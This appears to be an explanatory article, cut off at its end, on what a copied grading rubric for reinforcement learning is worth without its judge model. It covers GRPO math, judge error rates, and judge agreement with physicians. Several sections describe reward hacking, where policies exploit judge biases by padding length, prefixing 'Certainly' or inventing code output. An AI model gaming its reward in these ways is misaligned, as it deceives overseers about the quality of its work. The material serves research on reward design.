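# What a copied grading rubric is worth without its judge model

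## What a rubric reward is made of

A rubric reward is a score that one language model, the judge, gives to another model's answer after checking it against a written list of criteria, the rubric. Many papers call the judge a grader or verifier. The rubric is usually written for one prompt, with a weight on each criterion. Developers use these scores to train models by reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the policy, writes answers, the judge scores each one, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

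A rubric is rarely more than a page of plain text, so it is easy to copy. The file doesn't include the judge model, the judge's instructions, or any checks the developer ran before trusting the judge. How much a copied rubric is worth therefore depends on what each part of the reward contributes.

### Tasks without an answer key

In mathematics and programming, a short program can set the reward by comparing the final number with the known answer or running the code against tests. This is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. As cameronrwolfe explains in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, much of the recent progress in reasoning models came from it, partly because a hard rule is difficult to fool. A question about how to treat a patient and why has no fixed answer for such a rule to check against, since two good answers may have hardly a sentence in common.

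The older solution was a reward model, a network that learns from many human choices between pairs of answers. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), whose datasets several later papers reuse, argues that such models need many comparisons and tend to give too much weight to length and formatting. A developer can also ask a judge for a mark from one to ten. A rubric gives that judge more specific things to look for by splitting "is this good?" into smaller yes-or-no questions.

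Some rubrics are expensive, such as those physicians wrote for HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations. Gunjal and colleagues produced theirs more cheaply by having two OpenAI models write them from reference answers. Their medical dataset, RaR-Medicine, has 20,166 prompts with an average of 7.5 criteria each.

### The training loop

Training repeats a cycle of sampling, judging and updating. In the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues the policy was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. For each prompt it wrote 16 answers, GPT-4o-mini judged each of them, and an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, updated the policy. GRPO turns the rewards $r_1, \dots, r_n$ of a group of answers into advantages:

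$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that the advantage depends entirely on how an answer compares with other answers to the same prompt. So a judge that adds 0.1 to every score does no harm, because the mean also rises by 0.1 and the advantages stay the same.

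Uneven generosity does change the advantages. If the judge wrongly credits one criterion in one of eight equally good answers, that answer gets an advantage of about 2.65 and the other seven get about −0.38 each. These values are the same whether the criterion is worth one point or five, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes this inflation in groups where nearly all answers score alike. It also describes a fix, a variant called Dr. GRPO that drops the division so that a small error has a small effect again.

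Judging is a large part of the cost. Grading sixteen answers to a single prompt against a rubric of average length takes 120 verdicts. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, note that developers often buy these verdicts from a commercial provider or run their own judge with at least seven billion parameters. The cost is one reason to settle for a cheaper judge than one would like.

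### From verdicts to a number

Some criteria describe faults, and these carry negative weights. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, handle both kinds with one formula:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k \; + \; \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is the judge's verdict, which is 1 if the criterion holds for the answer and 0 otherwise. An answer earns a positive criterion's points by meeting it and a negative criterion's points by avoiding the fault it describes. The result lies between 0 and 1.

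The rubric file contains the weights, and any programmer can redo the sums. The difficulty is all in $g_k$. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) makes the same distinction in its formal definition, with separate symbols for the judge, the rule that combines the verdicts, and whatever produces the rubric.

Gunjal and colleagues use the term "explicit aggregation" for this kind of scoring, which takes a weighted sum of one verdict per criterion. In their alternative, implicit aggregation, the judge receives the whole rubric, with labels such as "Essential" or "Optional" instead of numerical weights, and returns a single rating from 1 to 10, which the training code rescales to between 0 and 1. This removes the need to tune weights, and it did somewhat better in their training runs. But the trade-offs between criteria now happen inside the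 judge, where no one can inspect them, so a copied rubric contains even less of the reward than it does under explicit aggregation. Whole-number ratings also produce ties, and the policy learns nothing from a group of answers that all get the same rating.

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, criticize the weighted sum because quite different patterns of verdicts can add up to the same reward, and because giving each criterion fixed points ignores how well it separates the answers being graded.

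### The full list of parts

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, argue against the idea that a rubric is "just" a prompt, and their open-source grading software exposes a long row of settings around it. OpenAI's *Graders*, a documentation page for a service that the company is now retiring, likewise puts the judge model, its prompt, the score range and the sampling settings in separate fields. Putting these sources together gives eight parts:

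- the criteria, as written sentences;
- the weights;
- the aggregation rule, including what happens when the judge cannot decide;
- the judge model, down to the dated version;
- the judge prompt, which tells the judge how to read the rubric, what counts as meeting a criterion and how to report its verdict;
- the decoding settings, such as the amount of randomness in the judge's output and how much reasoning it may do first;
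- a reference answer, if the judge sees one;
- calibration, meaning that the developer compares the judge with trusted labels and adjusts prompt, thresholds or weights until the two agree well enough.

The judge prompt affects how strictly a rubric is graded. Mahmoud and colleagues instruct their judges to mark a criterion as unmet if any part of it is missing, except that one example is enough for lists that begin with "such as" or "including". Without that exception, the same rubric is much harsher. They gave every judge the same message, so that only the model differed.

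### One rubric and two judges

An example from the appendix of *Rubrics as Rewards* shows how much can depend on a single verdict. The task is to decide how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis (blood that is far too acidic) in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but correcting the acidity that fast is dangerous, and the reference answer recommends about 150 mEq at first. The rubric has seven criteria, whose absolute weights sum to 23.

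Suppose the policy writes two answers. Answer A works through the formula and explains that only a fraction should be given at first, but never states the dose. Answer B gives the dose and omits only an optional remark about what the base deficit (a measure of excess acid) means.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies and applies the formula | 5 | met | met |
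| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | not met | met |
| Explains why the first correction is partial | 4 | met | met |
| Shows the steps leading to 780 mEq | 3 | met | met |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 3 | met | met |
| Remarks that the base deficit signals severe acidosis | 2 | met | not met |
| Fault: no mention of the risks of overcorrection | −1 | avoided | avoided |
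| Reward from a strict judge | | 18/23 | 21/23 |
| Reward from a judge that infers the dose | | 23/23 | 21/23 |

The strict judge prefers B. A more generous judge takes the right dose to be implied in A and credits the criterion. This is a false positive, meaning credit for something the answer does not do, and it makes A win. In a group of just these two answers, the advantages change from −1 for A and +1 for B to +1 for A and −1 for B. As *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes, normalization in a group of two keeps only the sign of the difference, so A gets the full advantage even though it wins narrowly. The policy learns to prefer an answer whose only figure for bicarbonate is five times the recommended first dose.

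The rubric was the same in both cases, word for word. The judges agreed on 13 of 14 verdicts.

One such error would have less effect in a real group of 16, unless the judge makes it every time an answer omits the dose. Real judges do make this error. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria from their training runs by type of error, and in 17.9% of them the judge had inferred a claim that the answer never made.

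A judge could also be stricter. The criterion about calculation steps also requires the answer to note "the adjusted dose", so a judge following the all-parts rule of Mahmoud and colleagues might fail A there too, lowering its score to 15/23. Or the judge might report that it cannot assess the dose. The software of Rao and Callison-Burch allows that verdict, and one of its settings then drops the criterion from the calculation. Under that setting A gets full marks, the same score the generous judge gave it.

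### What comes with the file

Oumi, an open-source library for training models, has a loader for RaR-Medicine. The loader's code shows that the dataset contains the question, its source, the reference answer, and a title, description and weight for each criterion. There is no field for a judge or a judge prompt.

Even the weights are less useful than they look. For explicit aggregation, Gunjal and colleagues did not use the printed numbers. They assigned weights by category label, giving 1.0 to essential criteria, 0.7 to important ones, 0.3 to optional ones and 0.9 to pitfalls (faults, which they reworded as things to get right). The choice of weights can change which answer wins. Suppose an answer C lacks only the warning about overcorrection. C beats answer B by 22/23 to 21/23 on the printed weights, but B beats C by 5.0/5.3 to 4.4/5.3 on the category weights. The Oumi loader passes on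 the printed numbers, so even with a perfect judge, a copier who relies on it would score the answer missing the safety warning above the one missing the remark, which reverses the original run's ranking.

Anyone copying a rubric also needs to check the signs of its weights. In the bicarbonate rubric, the item with weight −1 describes a fault ("Does not mention the risks"). But in the paper's example from its science dataset, the item with weight −1 says what a correct answer should do, which is that it "must not incorrectly assume" something. Under the formula above, a correct answer would lose the point. A good judge might work out what the writer meant, but the copier would have to notice the problem and either reword the item or explain it in the judge prompt.

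For this dataset the gaps are easy to fill, because the paper names its judge, gives the category weights, and prints the prompt for implicit aggregation. Gunjal and colleagues also used off-the-shelf judges, so someone copying the rubric has no calibration to reproduce. A rubric leaked from a company that keeps its judge prompt private and has spent months checking it against experts would be missing much more.

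### Three tests of worth

A copied rubric could count as "working" in at least three senses.

It is easiest to check whether a copied rubric gives the same scores as the original. This means running it with a replacement judge on a fixed set of answers and counting how often the verdicts match the original judge's. The check requires no training, but it does require the original verdicts or a trusted substitute, such as expert labels.

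A harder test than matching scores is whether the copy produces the same learning, meaning the same advantages within each group of answers. A copy can pass either test and fail the other. A replacement judge that marks every answer down by the same amount changes the scores but leaves the advantages the same. The bicarbonate judges matched on 93% of verdicts but still pushed the policy in opposite directions. A high rate of agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds until one knows where the disagreements fall.

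A copier presumably wants to end up with an equally good policy, as measured by people or judges that took no part in the training. The final policy can be as good even if the learning differed along the way, for instance because the replacement judge is better than the original. It can also be worse despite a promising start, since the policy goes on to write answers unlike any in the fixed set. Testing the final result requires training at least two policies with everything but the judge held constant, which is expensive. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) did this with five judges on the rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues, and changing only the judge produced a substantial spread in the results.

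## What judge errors do to training, in theory

Changing the judge changes the errors in the reward, and some errors do far more damage than others. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score for an answer $y$ as a sum:

$$S(y) = Q(y) + B(y) + \varepsilon$$

Here $Q$ is the answer's true quality, $B$ is bias (anything the judge consistently rewards or punishes apart from quality), and $\varepsilon$ is noise. They define reward hacking as a rise in the average of $B$ during training while the average of $Q$ stays flat or falls. They later planted known biases in a judge and trained models against it, but much can be worked out in theory before turning to those experiments.

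### Error rates for a single criterion

Suppose the policy's answers meet some criterion with probability $q$. Let FP be the probability that the judge credits an answer that does not meet it, and FN the probability that the judge refuses an answer that does. The expected credit is then

$$q(1-\text{FN}) + (1-q)\,\text{FP} \;=\; \text{FP} + (1-\text{FP}-\text{FN})\,q$$

The first term on the right is the credit the judge gives regardless of what the policy does. The factor in front of $q$, called Youden's index or $J$, is the judge's chance of crediting an answer that meets the criterion minus its chance of crediting one that doesn't. A perfect judge has $J = 1$, and one that guesses at random has $J = 0$.

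The false positive and false negative rates in the formula are conditional on whether the answer actually meets the criterion, but published figures often aren't. Mahmoud and colleagues report 10.3% false positives for GPT-4o-mini on medical rubrics. That figure, the false negatives and the agreement rate add up to 100%, so it is a share of all verdicts. If answers failed half of the criteria, the false positive rate in the formula would be about 20.6%.

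A hypothetical strict judge with FP = 2% and FN = 30% has the same $J$, 0.68, as a lenient one with FP = 30% and FN = 2%. If training raises $q$ from 0.2 to 0.6, the strict judge's expected credit rises from 0.156 to 0.428 and the lenient judge's from 0.436 to 0.708. The lenient judge gives more credit, but both show a gain of 0.272, when the true gain is 0.4.

GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which removes the free credit. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of faulty reward checks, point out that the remaining signal is proportional to $J$. The division by the standard deviation complicates this. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that for a pass-or-fail reward the average advantage of good answers exceeds that of bad ones by $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the judge's verdicts. For the two invented judges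 and a rubric with one criterion, the gap comes to:

| Share of answers that meet the criterion | Perfect judge | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.59 | 3.01 | 1.44 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| 90% | 3.33 | 1.41 | 2.40 |

So two judges with the same $J$ can give training signals of different strength. While the policy rarely meets the criterion, the lenient judge gives less than half the signal of the strict one, because undeserved credits obscure the few deserved ones. Once most answers meet the criterion, the strict judge gives the weaker signal.

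This may be why false positives have lowered scores more than false negatives in experiments that inject errors at random. Gupta and Joshi report that in coding runs by Rad and colleagues, the model scored 20.8 with clean rewards. With noise at $J = 0.3$, it scored 16.0 when the errors were mostly false negatives and 14.6 when they were mostly false positives. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports a smaller difference in mathematics, where a GRPO-trained model's score fell from 48.4 to 47.8 with 10% false negatives and to 46.8 with 10% false positives.

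Rad and colleagues also prove that, in the long run, the share of bad answers shrinks toward zero if $J$ is above zero, and errors only slow this down. If $J$ is zero the policy drifts, and if it is below zero the policy gets worse. Their experiments with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model show the same switch at $J = 0$. The finding that errors only slow training when $J$ is above zero is fragile, because the proof assumes unlimited training and no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Gupta and Joshi cite a study with a fixed budget and such a penalty, in which random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. In another study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were wrong, although $J$ was still 0.4.

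A rubric with several criteria has a $J$ for each one. Meeting criterion $k$ instead of missing it raises the expected score in proportion to $w_k J_k$, the printed weight times the judge's index for that criterion. Suppose a five-point criterion requires medical judgment and the judge's $J$ on it is only 0.4, while a three-point criterion is easy to check and has a $J$ of 0.9. Their effective weights are 2.0 and 2.7, so the three-point criterion counts more in training. Someone who copies every weight correctly can therefore still train on a different order of priorities.

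### What normalization cancels and what it leaves

A replacement judge that turns every reward $r$ into $a + br$, with $b$ positive, gives the same training signal as the original, because subtracting the mean removes $a$ and dividing by the standard deviation removes $b$. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) confirms this with experiments that varied the size of a harmful extra reward over a tenfold range. Training collapsed at every setting.

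Noise still affects training because it changes the order of the answers. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) treats judge noise as independent Gaussian error and analyzes how often an answer one standard deviation better than its group's average gets an advantage with the right sign. In a group of eight, this works out to about 86% of the time if the noise is as large as the true spread in quality, and about 70% if it is twice as large.

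Dividing by the standard deviation makes this worse when the answers are close in quality. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested leaving the division out. With a noisy learned reward, the win rate on a creative writing benchmark rose from 61.1% to 68.1%. The change made little difference with exact right-or-wrong rewards in mathematics, as expected if noise causes the problem.

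Fractional rewards are especially vulnerable to judge errors. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) studies rewards that average the votes of up to 40 people, and proves that normalization can amplify a single vote 40-fold in the worst case. Rubric rewards are also fractional, so a single wrong credit among equally good answers can have a large effect.

A judge can also be so lenient that every answer in a group passes, in which case all advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. With a single criterion and 16 answers, this happens 19% of the time when the judge credits each answer with probability 0.9, and 85% of the time at 0.99. In a longer rubric, other criteria may still give the answers different scores, but a criterion that every answer passes has no effect on the advantages, whatever its weight.

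The most dangerous bias is one that depends on something the policy can change. Suppose four answers all have a true quality of 0.6 and run to 200, 300, 400 and 500 words. An otherwise perfect judge adds 0.01 for every hundred words, so the scores are 0.62, 0.63, 0.64 and 0.65, and the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. A bias of a few hundredths therefore pushes the policy toward longer answers at full strength, and a bias a tenth of that size would push it exactly as hard.

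Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random errors with errors of this kind by adding each to a perfect checker for arithmetic problems. Random errors delayed training. A rule that rejected correct answers in a certain format also delayed it, because the model learned to avoid that format. When the checker accepted answers that were close but wrong, its false positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50, and training stalled below the level reached with a clean checker.

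Gupta and Joshi also had the checker accept any answer that contained a chosen word. With "Certainly", the model put the word in front of mostly sound reasoning and stopped improving early, reaching 64.3% accuracy. With "python", it learned to write code and invent the output, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%. With a clean checker, accuracy was 85.6%. The false positive rate at the start did not predict the result, since a model can collapse even when the faulty rule hardly ever applies to its first answers. This is a problem for anyone comparing judges before training, because the average error rate is the easiest thing to measure but doesn't show whether the policy can learn to cause the errors.

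### Over-optimization

A biased reward can help for a while and then do harm. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this by letting a large reward model stand in for human raters. They trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels and then optimized a policy against the small ones. The policy's score from the large model rose at first and later fell. For reinforcement learning, the curve was

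$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from where it started. The curve peaks at $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$. The value of $\alpha$ hardly depended on the size of the small reward model, so the benefit of a bigger one lay in a lower $\beta$, which raises the peak and postpones it. The small models had all learned from the same source of labels. This is an imperfect parallel to one rubric with several judges, but it suggests that a weaker judge may look fine early on and run out sooner.

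Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy score is true quality $X$ plus independent Gaussian noise $Z$, expected quality rises by $\text{Var}(X)/(\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Z))$ for each extra point of score, or half a point when the variances are equal. Such noise makes training less efficient but could not have caused the fall on its own. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) suggests that the fall comes from dependence between error and quality, because the features that earn undeserved reward also tend to make answers worse. In Wang and colleagues' terms, $\varepsilon$ slows the policy's improvement, while $B$ can make its quality decline.

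How far one can safely optimize depends on how much the reward captures about quality. For reward models trained on comparisons, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) finds that the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed. Doubling the useful $K$ therefore requires squaring the number of comparisons. The theorem doesn't cover a prompted judge, because it has no such dataset of its own, but a similar limit probably applies.

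*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a judge's errors on the best answers matter most, because the weight an optimized policy gives an answer grows exponentially with its reward. In the paper's calculations, a reward that ranks only the top 10% of answers correctly comes close to the best possible result at moderate divergence, even if it misranks everything else. Rubrics are prone to errors at the top because an excellent answer and a very good one can both meet every criterion and tie.

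### Accuracy and spread

A judge can also rank every answer correctly and still make training slow, if its rewards for the policy's own answers barely differ. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that as the variance of those rewards shrinks, the time the policy needs for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3.

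To test this, they treated a strong reward model as the truth and squeezed its scores together without changing their order. The squeezed version was perfectly accurate and had a variance of 0.111. Another reward model ranked only 66% of pairs correctly but had a variance of 0.630, and it improved a 2.8-billion-parameter model faster. Across all the rewards they tried, the correlation with true improvement after one pass through the data was 0.83 for variance and −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own answers. The second correlation is negative partly because they deliberately included the squeezed model. Accuracy mattered more later in training, when policies trained on the inaccurate rewards stopped improving sooner and sometimes got worse.

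Those runs used RLOO, which does not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. GRPO does, so it would undo a uniform shrinking of reward differences. It can't undo the loss of signal relative to noise, and *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the minimum noise in a GRPO update grows in inverse proportion to the reward variance. Not all variance is useful, however. At $q = 5\%$, the lenient judge in the table above produces over four times the variance of the strict one, but about 90% of the lenient judge's variance comes from errors.

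Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. Razin and colleagues prove that which of two reward models trains a policy better can depend on the policy, and their experiments with public reward models support this. This suggests that a judge's value for training isn't fixed. Even a copier who obtained the original judge might find that it separates a different policy's answers poorly.

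*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, sorts judge errors by their effect on learning. An error on an answer that the policy almost never writes has almost no effect. Refusing credit to a mediocre answer can even help, because a policy that gets decent rewards for mediocre work may stop improving.

This matters for rubrics because they give partial credit by design. The team trained Qwen3-1.7B on prompts with two formatting constraints. The model sometimes learned only the easier constraint when each earned half a point, but learned both when it was rewarded only for meeting both. In other cases, partial credit worked better. The team also tried to predict which of 13 reward models would train the best policy, using a version of accuracy that ignores harmless errors. This usually predicted better than ordinary accuracy, but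 the correlation stayed below 0.4.

### No rubric interprets itself

Even a carefully written rubric leaves room for judge error. Its criteria are written before the answers they will grade, so the judge has to decide whether each answer meets them. The writer can add instructions for deciding, but the judge has to interpret those too. The instructions have to end somewhere, so the reward always depends partly on how the judge reads them.

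Criteria vary a lot in how much they leave to the judge. Zhang and colleagues give the template "identifying [correct diagnosis] as the likely diagnosis". Once the writer fills in the brackets, the criterion contains the answer, and the judge only has to find it in the text. A criterion such as "is factually correct" contains no medical information, so FP and FN depend on the judge's own medical knowledge.

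A judge can also misgrade problems that it knows how to solve, as *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found with basic mathematics problems. The paper proposed having the judge first solve the problem separately, then showing it that solution as a reference while it graded.

Some evidence supports the objection that enough detail makes the judge irrelevant. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions, two authors without specialized legal expertise graded answers using the official answers and relevant documents. They agreed almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison in which a policy trained with rubrics written from reference answers scored 35.9 on HealthBench, against 32.0 with rubrics written without them. Splitting a judgment into more criteria also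 helps. If the errors are independent and the weights equal, the noise in the average of $k$ verdicts shrinks as $1/\sqrt{k}$.

But one judge's errors are unlikely to be independent, since the same tendencies affect every verdict. In the legal benchmark, the judge had the same official answers as the human graders, yet it rejected 15% of the answers they accepted and accepted only about 3% of those they rejected. It tended to fail answers that were consistent with the facts but underspecified.

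Grading errors occur even in mathematics, where the reference contains the complete answer. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which four setups of common answer-checking programs graded the same mathematically equivalent rewrites of correct answers. The setups accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them.

Mahmoud and colleagues provide the most direct evidence against the objection. They used detailed rubrics written for each prompt, and the weaker judge still gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the stronger one. That gap would not exist if the rubric text alone determined the verdicts. The mix of mistakes was nearly the same for both judges. In 32.9% of cases, the criterion required two things and the judge gave credit for only one, an error that longer criteria make more likely. In another 21.1%, the answer was on topic but never made the required claim.

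Adding detail to a rubric's criteria also can't make up for what its writer left out. Even if a judge applies an incomplete rubric perfectly, there is a gap between score and quality. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model with the stronger judge, judges that saw no rubric preferred the version from before training.

The objection is best taken as a claim about degree. A rubric full of criteria that state their answers should lose less when someone copies it without its judge. In the bicarbonate rubric, "about 150 mEq" tells any judge model the dose, but "explains why the first correction is partial" requires a judge that can tell a good explanation from a bad one. Even the dose criterion could be read two ways, and one judge in that example accepted an answer that never stated the dose.

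## How well judges agree with human experts, and what calibration adds

The false positive and false negative rates in these formulas have to be measured, usually by comparing a judge's verdicts on fixed answers with trusted labels. Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this in *RUBRICEVAL* for 3,486 items, each with an instruction, a real answer from an open model and one criterion.

Most of their labels came from models. Four judges, one each from DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, graded each answer against its whole list of criteria, and the team discarded every criterion on which all four agreed. The judges then graded the disputed criteria one at a time, and those they now agreed on became the easy subset of 2,034 items. For the rest, two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the four judges' arguments and each gave a verdict. If the verdicts matched, the item joined the hard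 subset of 1,452 items.

The main measure is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of met criteria that the judge marks as met and the share of unmet criteria that it marks as unmet. Guessing scores 50%, and Youden's index $J$ is twice the balanced accuracy minus one. GPT-4o, a 2024 model that many benchmarks have used as a judge, scored 84.41% on the easy subset and 55.97% on the hard one, a $J$ of only 0.12. Newer models did better on the hard subset, with 72.3% for GPT-5.1, 83.0% for Gemini 3 Pro and 84.8% for o3.

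o3 helped set the labels, so its score on these hard cases partly reflects agreement with itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55.7%, but it was at a disadvantage because it was one of the four judges whose disagreements were used to select the items. Two people labelled a random 160 items from both subsets, settling their differences by discussion, and matched 85.0% of the benchmark's labels, so roughly one label in seven is wrong or open to dispute. GPT-4o is an old judge, and it scored 56% on cases chosen for their difficulty. Its error rate on an ordinary rubric would be much lower.

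The way of asking mattered about as much as the model. Pan and colleagues tested two judges on a mixture of easy and hard items:

| Balanced accuracy | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole list at once, verdicts only | 63.4% | 61.0% |
| Whole list at once, with reasoning | 70.4% | 69.9% |
| One criterion at a time, verdict only | 75.5% | 69.0% |
| One criterion at a time, with reasoning | 82.2% | 77.4% |

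GPT-4.1 gained almost 19 points from instructions that are not in any rubric file. Better instructions also made different judges' scores more similar. When three judges used the cheapest method to grade the same answers from a small Qwen model, GPT-5.1 scored the model at 55% and GPT-4o at 80%. When the judges graded each criterion separately and with reasoning, the three scores ranged from 62% to 74%.

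Judges had the most trouble with criteria about format, persona, staying on topic, general quality and whether the answer completed the task. Most of these leave room for interpretation, but format doesn't, and a short program could check much of it. GPT-4o correctly judged whether things came in the required order only 61.3% of the time.

### Measures of agreement

Raw agreement, the share of a judge's verdicts that match the experts', can be high even for a useless judge. Suppose experts find that answers meet 90 of 100 criteria. Judge A marks all 100 as met. Judge B correctly marks 8 of the 10 unmet criteria as unmet, but also wrongly marks 8 of the 90 met ones as unmet. Both judges have 90% raw agreement, although Judge A catches none of the unmet criteria.

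| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 86% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.56 |

Macro-F1 treats "met" and "not met" as equally important. For each verdict it computes

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,\text{TP}}{2\,\text{TP}+\text{FP}+\text{FN}}$$

where TP, FP and FN count the correct, the wrongly given and the missed uses of that verdict, and then it averages the two results. Judge A never says "not met", so half of its macro-F1 is zero. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

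$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the raw agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement two graders would reach by chance, given how often each says "met". For judge A both are 90%, so its agreement is no better than chance.

Kappa also depends on the mix of labels. With the same error rates, judge B would have a kappa of 0.71 on a sample where answers meet half of the criteria. Comparing kappas between benchmarks is therefore risky. Comparing $J$ is safer because it doesn't depend on the mix.

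### Physicians and medical judges

OpenAI checked HealthBench's judge, GPT-4.1, against 60,896 physician grades covering 29,511 combinations of an answer and a criterion, usually with two physicians grading each. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports a macro-F1 of 0.709 for the judge. OpenAI published the judge prompt, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's medical answers, got 0.707 with the same model and settings on a sample of 3,000 rows. So when a developer names the judge and publishes its prompt, an outsider can get the same quality of grading.

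A score of 0.709 is better than it looks, because the physicians themselves disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They also marked 77% of criteria as met, so a judge that marked every criterion as met would match 77% of their grades but have a macro-F1 of only about 0.44. By a rough calculation from these figures, the physicians' kappa with one another was just under 0.4.

Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed most often on criteria about asking the user for missing information (30.0%), followed by emergency referrals (25.8%), and least often on those about expressing uncertainty (19.2%). But the criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in disagreement. Physicians agreed on clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on borderline ones. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in the user's question multiplied the odds of a split by about 2.5, while real medical uncertainty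 had no effect. Rewording the criteria would probably not remove much of the disagreement.

OpenAI's check covered only 34 general criteria that many conversations share. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, 85% of the graded criteria were specific to one conversation. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of 79 HealthBench conversations, tested current judges on such criteria. Two physicians labelled each of 997 items, and a further review settled their disagreements. Before that review, they agreed on 75.6% of items with identical wording (kappa 0.51).

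| Judge | Macro-F1 | Average error in score | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, thinking off | 0.851 | −0.046 | 0.144 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.850 | −0.087 | 0.187 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low thinking | 0.846 | −0.141 | 0.184 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, thinking off | 0.824 | −0.192 | 0.226 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.795 | −0.219 | 0.261 |
| One physician against the other | 0.756 | | 0.235 |

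The error columns are for a conversation's total score. Every judge graded more strictly than the reviewed labels. An open model with 27 billion parameters, small enough for one GPU, did as well as Claude Opus 5.5. This is good news for anyone who has a rubric but no access to the original judge.

These scores don't show that the judges grade better than physicians, because the judges were compared with the reviewed labels and the physicians with each other. The choice of reference labels can change the result by more than the choice of judge. Against the reviewed labels, the two physicians scored 0.858 and 0.898, higher than any judge, although this flatters them because the labels are partly their own. *JHealthBench-L* compared English-language judges with individual HealthBench physicians on 412 overlapping rows, and the judges scored about 0.67, while the physicians agreed with one another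 at 0.728.

Some of the problems were in the rubrics themselves, and copying a rubric copies its mistakes. About a third of the 67 criteria that reviewers flagged had defects inherited from HealthBench. One criterion deducted 8 points for telling the user what to do while emergency services were on their way. Another rubric could both award 7 points and deduct 10 for the same advice about skipping a dose.

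Qwen3.8-27B scored lower with its thinking mode on (0.820 to 0.825), which seems to contradict Pan and colleagues. The likely reason is that HealthBench's prompt asks for a written explanation whether thinking is on or off, and even a short explanation may provide most of the benefit of longer reasoning.

Frontier judges do much worse without a rubric. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) had judges compare medical answers head to head with no criteria, as clinical specialists had done. The judges mostly agreed with the specialists on the best system but not on the order of the others. The average rank correlation was 0.467 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.267 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.200 for GPT-5.5, which favored its own answers. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of financial tasks, a detailed rubric raised the correlation between judge and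 expert scores from 0.20 to 0.62. The rubric text therefore helps even a strong judge, but it didn't remove the judge's bias, which in finance was toward leniency.

### Judging the work of agents

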